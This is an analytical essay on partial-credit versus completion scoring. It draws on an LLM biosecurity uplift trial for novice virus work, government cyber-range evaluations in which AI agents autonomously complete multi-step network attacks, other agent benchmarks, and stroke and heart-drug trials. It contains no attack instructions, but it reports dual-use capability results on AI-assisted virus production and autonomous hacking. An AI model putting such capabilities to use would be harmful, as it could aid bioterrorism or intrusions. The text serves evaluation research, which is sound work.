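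Registering the whole list of steps would have removed the need to guess. Researchers can then score each person by the furthest step they reached, which still distinguishes between people if the task turns out to be harder than expected. They must check in advance that the steps come in a fixed order, and the virus production milestone evidently had no fixed place in the order.

The team could also have registered the step analysis later, in its second registration. By then it knew that completions were rare but not which group they came from, and it used this knowledge to change the statistical test. Registering the step analysis then would have made the result considerably more convincing.

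Early steps are easy to grade too generously. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the think tank RAND to re-examine the AI group's laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. The trial had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the correct materials for cloning. Many of them had requested several items from the list, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones.

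Only 33 people made the right choice of what to use in their last attempt. Four of them used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 did.

The recoding changes the apparent cause of failure. Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who got the materials right went on to succeed (21%), so most failures seemed to happen in the hands-on work. Under the new coding, 12 of 29 did (41%), and many of the failures came from a choice that people could have made correctly at a computer. The recoded figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether it would still lead at this step.

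### If a progress measure had been the primary outcome

The trial would still have reported no significant difference if the milestones had been its primary outcomes, because none of the four comparisons reached the 5% level. Among the people who attended regularly, the smallest P value was 0.062.

Requiring all three core milestones, to match the actual primary outcome, would hardly have helped. Only ten people in each group reached the milestone for virus production, so at most 13% of either group could have met the combined criterion. If few of those ten also reached the other two milestones, the counts might have been no higher than the counts of full completions.

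Adding up the milestones would have used more of the data. Across the four tasks, the AI group reached 104 milestones, or 1.35 per person, and the internet group reached 84, or 1.11 per person. The significance of this difference depends on how often the same people reached several milestones, which the published totals don't show. The one-sided P would be about 0.03 if the tasks were unrelated and about 0.10 if every pair of tasks had a correlation of 0.4. The higher P is more plausible because the team assumed a correlation of 0.4 between cell culture and virus production when it planned the trial, and the full completions were clustered in a few people.

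The step analysis comes closest to a positive result, but whether it counted as one would have depended on the exact rule. A prediction that the probability of benefit would exceed 95% in at least one of the four tasks would have succeeded, since the highest was 96.4%, but a prediction that it would exceed 95% in all four would have failed. The first rule is lenient because it allows four chances of a false positive. A prediction about a single odds ratio for all four tasks would have been better and might have succeeded, but the paper reports only a separate model for each task.

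A registered step count could therefore have changed the headline from "no significant difference" to "AI helps beginners get further". That finding would be weaker evidence of bioterrorism risk than it sounds, because the danger comes from a finished virus. Active Site says it made completing all three core tasks the primary outcome because failing any one of them means failing to make a virus. That choice was sensible for the question but turned out to be poor for the sample size. Since nobody registered the step analysis, it can suggest a prediction for the next trial but can't give a conclusive result for this one.

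### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about the trial before they could know its results: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

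| | Internet group | AI group |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. All three groups overestimated both rates, though the differences between groups are uncertain because each had so few people. The virologists were furthest from the actual rates but predicted the smallest relative benefit, about 1.3-fold, which happens to be close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. The superforecasters predicted about twofold. The forecasters were therefore wrong partly because they underestimated how hard the tasks are for any beginner, as the trial's planners had too.

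Parry and colleagues ranked the forecasters on 12 questions whose answers were known, but they don't list the questions. All the forecasts they report for the trial's results are about completing the three core tasks. They report none for milestones, steps or other partial progress, so we can't tell whether the AI group's lead at 21 of 22 steps would have surprised the experts as much as the completion rates did.

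The forecasters also used completion to judge the danger. They estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, they gave a median estimate of 0.7%. The report includes no comparable question about a trial in which AI helped people get several steps further without changing how many finished.

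### Two readings of the result

On one reading, AI helped the beginners modestly, but the trial was too small to show it in the primary outcome. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, completed cell culture sooner and got further in every task. Hong and colleagues argue that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, for instance if they have more than eight weeks.

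Active Site adds that success rates for single tasks and steps were closer to 50%, which made differences easier to detect. For completed tasks, this is true only of cell culture. The rates for the next three tasks were between 7% and 18%, so they offer little more evidence than the primary outcome does.

The trial may also have understated what the models could do. METR points out that such trials measure the model and the user's skill together, and that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped with troubleshooting. However, neither uploading more images nor using the models more heavily predicted success at cell culture.

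On the other reading, AI helped people get started, but many of them then got stuck. Cloning is the best evidence for this. More people reached the milestone with AI than without it (22 against 18), but fewer finished (12 against 14). In RNA quantification, twice as many people reached the milestone with AI (14 against 7), but only three more finished.

These numbers are small, and a lower finishing rate after the milestone doesn't necessarily mean that AI did harm. If AI helps weaker participants reach the milestone, a smaller share of those who reach it will finish. That can't explain why the AI group had fewer completions in total, but a difference of two people could easily be chance.

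Participants may, however, have gotten stuck because the models misled them. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, describes models that quickly gave plausible but wrong answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues found the same in the transcripts. The AI group seems to have noticed, since its belief that the models were helping fell between week 2 and week 8, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

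Torres thinks the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Luca Righetti, another senior author, warns against dismissing the fact that any beginners succeeded. These positions are compatible, because Torres is talking about the effect of AI and Righetti is talking about how capable the beginners were. Most of the beginners who completed the core sequence did so without AI.

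The completion rate, the time taken and the number of attempts all suggest that AI assistance helped modestly in cell culture. In cloning, the second reading fits the evidence better. The pooled estimate of 1.42 averages over both tasks, so it doesn't describe either one well.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held people back, and Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later that year. If wrong advice was the main obstacle in cloning, completions should rise sharply with the newer models, even if the share of people who start the task barely changes. A step count that weights every step equally could easily miss such an improvement.

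## Partial scores and full completion in AI agent benchmarks

When a benchmark reports both a partial score and a completion rate, results from successive AI models show which rose first. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published such results for The Last Ones, a simulated company network without active defenders. A full attack takes 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

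### Steps and completions on a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions, by an Anthropic model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview.

| Model | Full completions | Average steps completed (of 32) |
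|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | shown only on a chart |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | shown only on a chart |

The partial score rose before the pass rate did. Every model before Mythos Preview had a pass rate of zero, but their step counts differed, and Opus 4.6 got further than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. But the step count was a poor guide to how soon a model would finish. The best model released by February 2026 completed half of the steps on average, and a model announced in April finished.

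Most of the rise in average steps, from 16 to 22, came from the three runs that Mythos Preview finished, so it is not evidence of improvement separate from those completions. Those runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The other seven averaged about 18, only two more than Opus 4.6's average.

If every step were equally hard, an agent that averages 16 of 32 steps would pass each step it reaches about 95% of the time and finish about 22% of its runs, and an agent that averages 22 steps would finish about 46%. The actual completion rates were zero and 30%. Both are lower than predicted, as we would expect if a few steps were much harder than the others. But ten runs are too few to rule out equal difficulty, because an agent with a 22% completion rate would finish none of ten runs about 9% of the time.

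Fast early progress didn't always last. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, tested models whose parameters anyone can download. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It would have ranked first in a study that measured only the speed of reaching step 7. AISI adds that the curves don't show why a model stalls. It might lack the skill for one particular step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

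A fixed sequence can also leave abilities untested. AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that come before it. AISI pointed out that this failure gave little evidence of how well the model could attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

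Completion rates can go from zero to 100% within a few model releases. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) describes AISI's December 2026 results on a harder network called Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, while GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12. A setup error made the task easier for both Astra models by giving them more initial access than AISI had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate of zero did not indicate that this change was coming. A count of completed steps might have, but AISI would have had trouble listing the steps in advance because it had not planted a route through the network.

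These comparisons can't show whether the changes that raised step counts also produced the completions, because successive models differ in size, training data and training methods at once. Both scores also depend on the token limit. AISI stopped runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress.

The step count also depends on how the network's designers divided the attack into steps, which they counted equally. If the first 16 steps take an expert five of the 20 hours, an agent that stops there has completed 50% of the attack by steps but only 25% by expert time. If the designers had split one early step into five, every model that passed it would have gained four steps without getting further in the attack.

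### Whether the two scores rank systems alike

A partial score could still be useful for comparing systems if it ranked them in the same order as the pass rate. In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software through which a model uses tools and acts. The 82 tasks were jobs for a research intern, such as checking a paper's results against its experiment logs. Each task had about six checks on average, and an attempt passed only if it met every requirement.

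The share of checks passed was higher than the pass rate for every combination. Wang and colleagues report a gap of 21.7 to 35.9 percentage points, although the smallest gap in their table is 19.1. Failed attempts passed 52% to 66% of the checks on average. The paper describes these attempts as tripping on a single check, but on average they missed two or three; an attempt that missed one check in six would have passed 83%.

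The paper's figures indicate that weaker models had larger gaps mainly because they failed more often. The gap is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the share of checks that failed attempts pass. The best combination failed 32% of the tasks and passed 66% of the checks on those tasks, which gives a gap of about 21 points. The combination with the largest gap failed 60% and passed 61% of the checks on those tasks, which gives about 37 points. The paper also suggests that weaker models solve more tasks partially, while a strong model either solves a task or fails it with little progress, but the strongest model's failures were among the closest to complete.

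Rankings by the two scores were only moderately similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). Qwen-3.6-Plus in the Hermes Agent harness came fourth by pass rate but tied for 13th by checks passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the Claude Code harness came 15th by pass rate and seventh by checks passed. Chance could explain much of the difference between the rankings, because each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once. A pass rate therefore has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and 11 of the 20 pass rates lay between 51% and 60%.

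Pass rates and partial-credit scores agreed much more closely on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks. Its November 2026 leaderboard gives both for 15 combinations, and their rank correlation is about 0.97. The pass rates range from 5.7% to 45.9%, and two reasonable measures are more likely to agree when systems differ that widely.

Models with similar pass rates on this leaderboard can have different partial scores. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 37 tasks with a partial score of 48.4%, while MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in its better-scoring harness, completed 36 with a partial score of 58.9%. If completed tasks count as 100%, Sol earned about 26% of the credit on the tasks it failed and MiniMax about 42%. A buyer of finished work would see almost no difference between them, but someone who planned to correct the output might prefer MiniMax, if more credit means less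 correction.

That condition can fail because an agent may earn partial credit for everything except the point of the task. In one of the research tasks, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, which can be recognised because all the results end in the same digits. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code noticed the pattern. The same model in Hermes Agent came close to meeting many of the scoring criteria but missed the fabrication. On another task, which tests whether agents notice problems in data, the 20 combinations passed 45% of the checks on average, but only 5% of them completed the task.

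On other tasks, partial credit added no information because agents nearly always passed either all the checks or none. When agents had to detect unfairly strong or weak baselines in a paper, 45% of combinations completed the task, and the average share of checks passed was also 45%. Wang and colleagues use the pass rate as their main score, partly because incomplete checks might penalise a valid alternative route.

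### Assigning partial credit from logs

These two benchmarks use programs to check progress. Many agent tasks have no such checks for intermediate progress, so someone has to read what the agent did. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) developed an automated method for doing this in DeepRed, a set of ten security challenges in which an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a test machine. No agent completed any challenge in preliminary tests, so every model would have had a pass rate of zero.

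The researchers took the checkpoints for each challenge from a published solution and weighted them equally. One language model summarised the log of an attempt, and another used the summary to mark each checkpoint as reached or not. The second model had to base its marks on what the agent achieved, whichever tool the agent used.

To check the labels, four people marked 60 attempts, with two people marking each attempt. Their average kappa was 0.78. Al-Kaswan and colleagues then compared 12 pairings of a summarising model and a judging model with the human labels. The best pairing reached a kappa of 0.72, nearly as high as the agreement between people. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement was worse than chance with all four judges, probably because the summaries had lost or distorted the evidence. The 0.72 may be slightly too high, since the researchers chose the best pairing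 using the same attempts on which they measured agreement.

Ten models made three attempts at each challenge. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of the checkpoints on average, the next four models reached 20% to 22%, and the weakest reached 5%. The partial score therefore separated the best and worst models but not the middle group. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 actions, so the score mainly measures how well they start.

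DeepRed was a favourable case for this method. The researchers chose challenges with clear intermediate stages, and each challenge had a single solution path. Even so, human graders at first needed several hours per attempt and had to understand computer security.

In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, Qin, Yin and Wang (2026) also automated checklist writing. A language model wrote 713 items for 87 tasks, using each task's instructions and official test but none of the attempts. Another model then marked each item from the attempt's log, or abstained if the log had too little evidence.

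The resulting score was a moderate guide to success. If we pick at random one attempt that passed the official test and one that failed, the passing attempt has the higher score about 69% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When a language model gave each attempt a single overall score, the figure was 62%. In one attempt, the log supported all nine checklist items, but the saved file failed the official test.

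Qin and colleagues used the score to study skills, which are written instructions that an agent can consult while it works. They compared 1,946 pairs of attempts with and without a skill. In 879 pairs, the skill didn't change whether the attempt passed. The partial score rose by more than 0.10 in 20.9% of these pairs and fell by more than 0.10 in 18.7%.

The paper presents these changes as effects that the pass rate hides. There were about 184 improvements and 164 declines, but random variation between runs would also produce similar numbers of each. Researchers could test which explanation is right by comparing pairs of attempts that both lacked the skill and measuring how often the score changed by that much.

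### Passing tests and usable work

A pass rate has a similar weakness if work can meet its criterion without being usable. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed all of the original developers' tests in 38% of runs (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed 15 runs by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work.

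Four of the 15 passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had an error in its main function that the developers' tests missed. Passing the tests was a surrogate measure of usable code, as a laboratory value can be for a patient's recovery.

Code that passed the tests still needed less work than code that failed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix the code that passed and 42 minutes across all 15 runs, which implies about 48 minutes for the code that failed. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task. The agent never delivered a finished product, but measured by the work remaining, it often got a long way towards one.

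The sample is small. Finding no acceptable results among the four test-passing runs is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 60%, and finding none among all 15 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 22%. METR's staff, rather than the projects' maintainers, judged the code and roughly estimated the repair times. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is long out of date, so the study is more useful as evidence about scoring than about what agents can do.

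### Acceptable projects and relative quality

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter criterion for finished work, with human evaluators judging whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. The benchmark contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis, each paired with the work a professional delivered. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that an agent's work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

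The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. To detect smaller differences, the researchers added an Elo score, a relative rating used in chess. Evaluators compare two agents' work on the same project and choose whichever is closer to complete, or the better one if both are complete. An agent with a 400-point lead is favored 10 to 1 to win a comparison. The human professionals' score is fixed at 1,000.

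Mazeika and colleagues found that all the agents scored far below 1,000 but that newer models were steadily getting closer. The relative score could detect this improvement even while almost every project still failed. Completion rates then rose quickly. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the index's makers, reported a completion rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

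The completion rate is also an agent's chance of matching or beating the human work, so we can convert it to the Elo scale. An agent with a completion rate of p would score 1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)):

| Best agent | Completion rate | Elo score implied by that rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 364 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the leader before July 2026 | 4.17% | 455 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | 709 |
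| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 939 |

The last column shows how the scale stretches differences near zero. Its values are not the published scores, which also depend on comparisons between agents. The rise from 2.5% to 4.17% adds 91 points but corresponds to only four more projects out of 240. Even if the newer agent completed the same six projects as the older one and four others, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.125). Comparisons between failed projects could help, because they provide evidence from the other 230.

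These comparisons cannot show how far a failed project is from acceptance. If one agent beats another with odds of 10 to 1, the Elo formula implies that its odds of matching the human work are also ten times the other agent's. But one unusable animation can be much better than another and still be unusable. Researchers can test the formula's assumption only once some agents complete a fair number of projects.

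Part of the rise in completions may also come from the software around the models, because the Center for AI Safety tested the July models with stronger harnesses. The index therefore tracks what the best available systems can do and cannot isolate the effect of a better model.

### A graded measure that remained inconclusive

A more controlled study can compare versions of the same system, but a graded score doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) asked models to write a harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. Each model saw results from five development games and revised its harness twice. The researchers then tested every version on 20 other games. They ran the process three times for each of nine combinations of a model and a reasoning setting, giving 27 independent series of harnesses.

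The score gives partial credit for a game based on the levels completed, but an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count more, and using more actions than human players did lowers the score. The primary comparison was the average change on the 20 other games between the first harness and the second revision.

The average rose by 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35, so the result is compatible with no benefit or with a useful one. Fifteen series improved and 12 got worse. With 27 series, the study had 80% power to detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a true gain of 2.80 points with the same power would take about 145 series.

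More runs of the same harnesses would have helped less. The researchers played the 20 games ten times with one unchanged harness, and its score had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. If that is typical, variation between runs explains only about a quarter of the variance in the changes. Most of the rest comes from real differences between series, since some revisions raised scores a lot and others lowered them. By this calculation, even unlimited testing would reduce the smallest detectable change only from 6.5 to about 5.7 points. Lehmann and Vahdati estimate that testing every harness just ten times would cost about $145,000.

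The results also depended on the choice of games. The average gain was 8.42 points on the five development games, which the models used for their revisions, and a third of that on the other 20. Scoring only the development games would have greatly overstated how well the improvement carried over.

The researchers also tried a rule that keeps whichever of the three harnesses scored best on the development games. Under this rule, they kept the original harness in nine of the 27 series. The average gain on the other games rose to 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, which excludes zero. They specified the rule after the results on those games were available and say it still needs a prospective test.

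## What clinical trials learned about graded and substitute outcomes

Medical researchers have argued about graded outcomes for decades, and later trials have shown how some of their choices turned out. Researchers sometimes measure the result that matters on a finer scale, such as how disabled a stroke patient is rather than only whether the patient can live independently. They also sometimes measure an earlier event that they expect to lead to the result, such as a drop in irregular heartbeats when the aim is to prevent deaths.

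Graded and substitute outcomes are easy to confuse because both replace a rare yes-or-no event with something more sensitive. But less disability benefits a patient whatever happens next, while a steadier heartbeat may be no benefit on its own. Progress measures for AI agents include both kinds of outcome. Partly working code can save a programmer time, as METR's repair estimates suggested, but completing half of the steps towards making a virus produces no virus.

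### Shifts along a disability scale

The modified Rankin scale runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Patients who score 0, 1 or 2 can live independently, and those who score 5 are bedridden and need constant care. *Outcome selection of randomized controlled trials in acute stroke* counted 78 trials of Western medicine that named a primary outcome. Of these, 48 used the Rankin scale, nearly always 90 days after the stroke.

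Many trials turned the score into a pass or fail, but researchers disagreed about where to put the cutoff. Some counted only 0 and 1 as a good result, some included 2, and some included 3. This choice could change a trial's conclusion. ECASS II, an 800-patient trial of the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, found no significant benefit with its planned cutoff between 1 and 2, but a cutoff between 2 and 3 gave a positive result.

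A shift analysis uses the whole scale, usually by fitting an ordinal logistic regression that estimates a single odds ratio across all six possible cut points. The ordinal model in Active Site's trial did much the same for steps.

In 2007, the Optimising Analysis of Stroke Trials Collaboration tested how much this helps on real data. In *Can we improve the statistical analysis of stroke trials?*, Bath, Gray and colleagues reanalysed 55 data sets from 47 trials with 54,173 patients, using outcomes on the Rankin scale and similar scales. They chose treatments that had shown benefit or harm, in the trial itself or in a pooled analysis, so a good test had a fair chance of detecting an effect. They applied 16 statistical tests to each data set and ranked the tests by how strong an effect each found.

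Ordinal logistic regression ranked best, with an average rank of 6.1, while the three pass-or-fail comparisons had average ranks between 8.9 and 10.0. A cut between "excellent" and everything else gave a significant result in 5 of the 54 data sets (9.3%). Ordinal regression did so in 14 (25.9%), so even the best-ranked method gave no significant result in most data sets.

A test could also find more effects because it is too lenient. Bath and colleagues checked this by resampling data from three trials so that only chance could produce a difference between the groups, and the leading tests did not give too many false positives. Graded analysis also showed worse results with treatment in two trials, MAST-E and STIPAS, that had reported no effect on pass-or-fail outcomes.

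### How many patients the full scale saves

Gray, Bath and Collier, in *Calculation of sample size for stroke trials assessing functional outcome*, used the same 55 data sets to estimate how large each trial should have been. For ordinal regression, the number of patients needed in each group is

n = 6(z₁ + z₂)² / [(log OR)² × (1 − Σπᵢ³)],

where OR is the odds ratio, πᵢ is the average share of patients in category i, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and the power (1.96 and 1.28 for a 5% level and 90% power). To detect an odds ratio of 1.5, a trial needs about 390 patients per group if seven categories are equally common. With only two equal categories it needs about 510, and with a split of 20% to 80% about 800.

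In the real data, the full scale reduced the required sample by a median of 28% compared with a cut for a good outcome, and the middle half of the savings ran from 14% to 53%. The saving varied with the treatment:

| Treatment | Data sets | Median sample with the full scale, relative to pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational therapy | 7 | 0.44 |
| Antiplatelet drugs | 4 | 0.51 |
| Drugs to protect brain cells | 17 | 0.71 |
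| Specialised stroke units | 8 | 0.88 |
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 10 | 1.22 |
| All 55 data sets | 55 | 0.72 |

Trials of clot-dissolving drugs were the exception, needing 22% more patients with the full scale than with a pass-or-fail outcome. Gray and colleagues explain that these drugs reduce disability but also cause fatal bleeding in some patients, mainly those with severe strokes. A single odds ratio averages the gains at the good end of the scale with the losses at the bad end. The ten-step task had a similar problem when only one step improved. The 22% figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten data sets, but the group still recommended that trials of such drugs keep a pass-or-fail outcome.

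*Statistical reanalysis of vascular event outcomes*, which covered trials of preventive treatments with 254,223 participants, found that ordinal methods did better than binary ones for strokes graded into four or more levels of severity. With three levels, the two were about equally efficient.

A statistically significant shift on a graded outcome can also be due to chance. In a trial of 1,722 stroke patients, those given the drug NXY-059 showed a small shift towards less disability (P = 0.038) but no improvement on two other scores. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) reports a second trial, with 3,306 patients and the same graded primary outcome, that found no significant shift (odds ratio 0.94, 95% interval 0.83 to 1.06). The first result was probably due to chance, even though the graded outcome had been named in advance.

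### Putting a value on each level

Many researchers kept using pass-or-fail outcomes. *Analysis of the Modified Rankin Scale in Randomised Controlled Trials*, which covers trials published between 2007 and 2014, found no dramatic move to ordinal methods. Ganesh, Luengo-Fernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Weights for ordinal analyses of the modified Rankin Scale in stroke trials*, suggest this is because doctors find a shift across the scale hard to interpret and because the analysis values every transition equally, although patients do not. Some patients would rather die than live at level 5 (severe disability), but the scale ranks death as worse.

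One reply is to give each level a utility, a number for how much people value being in that state. Nogueira and Jovin (2017) used the following utilities in DAWN, a trial of removing blood clots from the brain 6 to 24 hours after a stroke:

| Rankin score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10.0 | 9.1 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |

Moving a patient from level 4 to level 3 adds 3.2 points, while moving one from level 1 to level 0 adds 0.9. A patient who survives at level 5 scores the same as one who dies.

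The average utility was originally DAWN's only primary outcome. Thirty months into the trial, while the results were still blinded, the US Food and Drug Administration asked for the share of patients living independently to become a second one. Both outcomes showed a large benefit among the 206 patients. The average utility was 5.5 with clot removal and 3.4 without it, and the share living independently was 49% with it and 13% without. An effect this large would have shown up on almost any sensible measure, so we can't tell from DAWN which outcome is better.

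The choice of utilities matters more when the effect is small. Rebchuk, O’Neill and colleagues (2020), in *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale*, applied nine published sets of utilities, all based on the same quality-of-life questionnaire, to 18 major stroke trials. For 13 trials, all nine sets agreed with the published verdict on whether the effect was significant. The others were less stable:

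| Trial | Published result | Sets of utilities that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| PROACT II | Significant | 0 of 9 |
| ECASS III | Significant | 0 of 9 |
| THRACE | Significant | 1 of 9 |
| INTERACT2 | Not significant | 4 of 9 |
| REVASCAT | Significant | 5 of 9 |

Rebchuk and colleagues count only the last three trials as unstable, because the nine sets of utilities agreed with each other on PROACT II and ECASS III. But in those two trials, switching from a cut to any of the nine sets would have reversed the verdict. Both trials tested clot-dissolving drugs, where a cut tends to have more power.

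Utilities state a value judgement that remains open to dispute, so a trial has to fix them in advance. *International Care Bundle Evaluation in Cerebral Hemorrhage Research (I-CATCHER)*, a recent trial protocol, makes the utility-weighted score its primary outcome and keeps the ordinary shift and several pass-or-fail results as secondary ones. Ganesh and colleagues sought weights in patients' outcomes over the next five years, including death, dementia and the cost of care. An agent benchmark could similarly weight each checkpoint by how much work it saves the person who has to finish the task.

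### The heart drugs that worked on the wrong measure

After a heart attack, some patients have frequent extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and extra beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, so suppressing the extra beats seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began at 27 centres in June 1987, tested that assumption with the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

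Patients first tried the drugs openly to see whether any suppressed their extra beats. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the drugs did so in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (75%). Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which researchers randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which. The primary outcome was sudden cardiac death.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
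|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests, preliminary count | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| All deaths, preliminary count | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| All deaths, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

The final count comes from Journal Watch (1991). The researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide in April 1989, after an average follow-up of ten months. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* records that they stopped the moricizine part in August 1991, again because of excess deaths.

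CAST is unusually strong evidence against the surrogate because a drug had already suppressed extra heartbeats in everyone in the main comparison, so failed suppression could not explain the deaths. If suppression had been the primary outcome, the trial would probably have counted as a success.

An earlier, much smaller trial shows how that could happen. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes the trial, which compared another heart-rhythm drug, lorcainide, with a placebo. In the sixth week, 2 of 24 patients on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the investigators called lorcainide effective against arrhythmias. By then, 9 of the 48 patients originally given the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo.

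The heart recordings covered only survivors. When deaths are counted along with severe arrhythmias, 11 of 33 patients on lorcainide (33%) and 14 of 35 on placebo (40%) had bad outcomes, and most of the apparent benefit disappears. The Rankin scale avoids this error by giving death a score. An agent benchmark needs a similar rule for runs that crash or time out.

CAST's patients had had heart attacks, at a time when few such patients received procedures to restore blood flow, so the trial doesn't show that these drugs harm everyone. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the result too far, to patients with other heart conditions and to drugs the trial never tested.

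### Why correlation is not enough

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition in the same year as the first CAST results. A measure is a valid surrogate if a test for a treatment effect on the measure is also a valid test for an effect on the final outcome. The main condition, in the notation of *Informed decision‐making*, is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

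where λ is the risk of the final event at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then and Z is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient received must tell us nothing more about the patient's risk. The surrogate must also predict the final outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must change the average risk.

Suppose an old version of an agent reaches a milestone in 40 of 100 runs and finishes 20 of them. A new version reaches it in 80 of 100 runs and also finishes 20. Every run that finishes has passed the milestone, so the milestone predicts success within each version. But doubling the milestone rate has produced no extra completions. Prentice's condition fails because a run that reaches the milestone has a 50% chance of finishing with the old version and only 25% with the new one.

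*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* quotes the statisticians Fleming and DeMets: "a correlate does not a surrogate make". A treatment can affect the final outcome without acting through the surrogate, and a third factor can affect both the surrogate and the outcome. In an agent benchmark, for example, easy tasks would produce both high partial scores and many completions, so the two would be correlated even if raising the partial score on a hard task never led to a completion.

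Researchers often use four conditions to check whether a surrogate meets Prentice's definition. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* lists them for a multiple sclerosis drug. The treatment must significantly affect the final outcome and the surrogate, the surrogate must be correlated with the final outcome, and the treatment's effect on the final outcome must stop being significant after adjustment for the surrogate.

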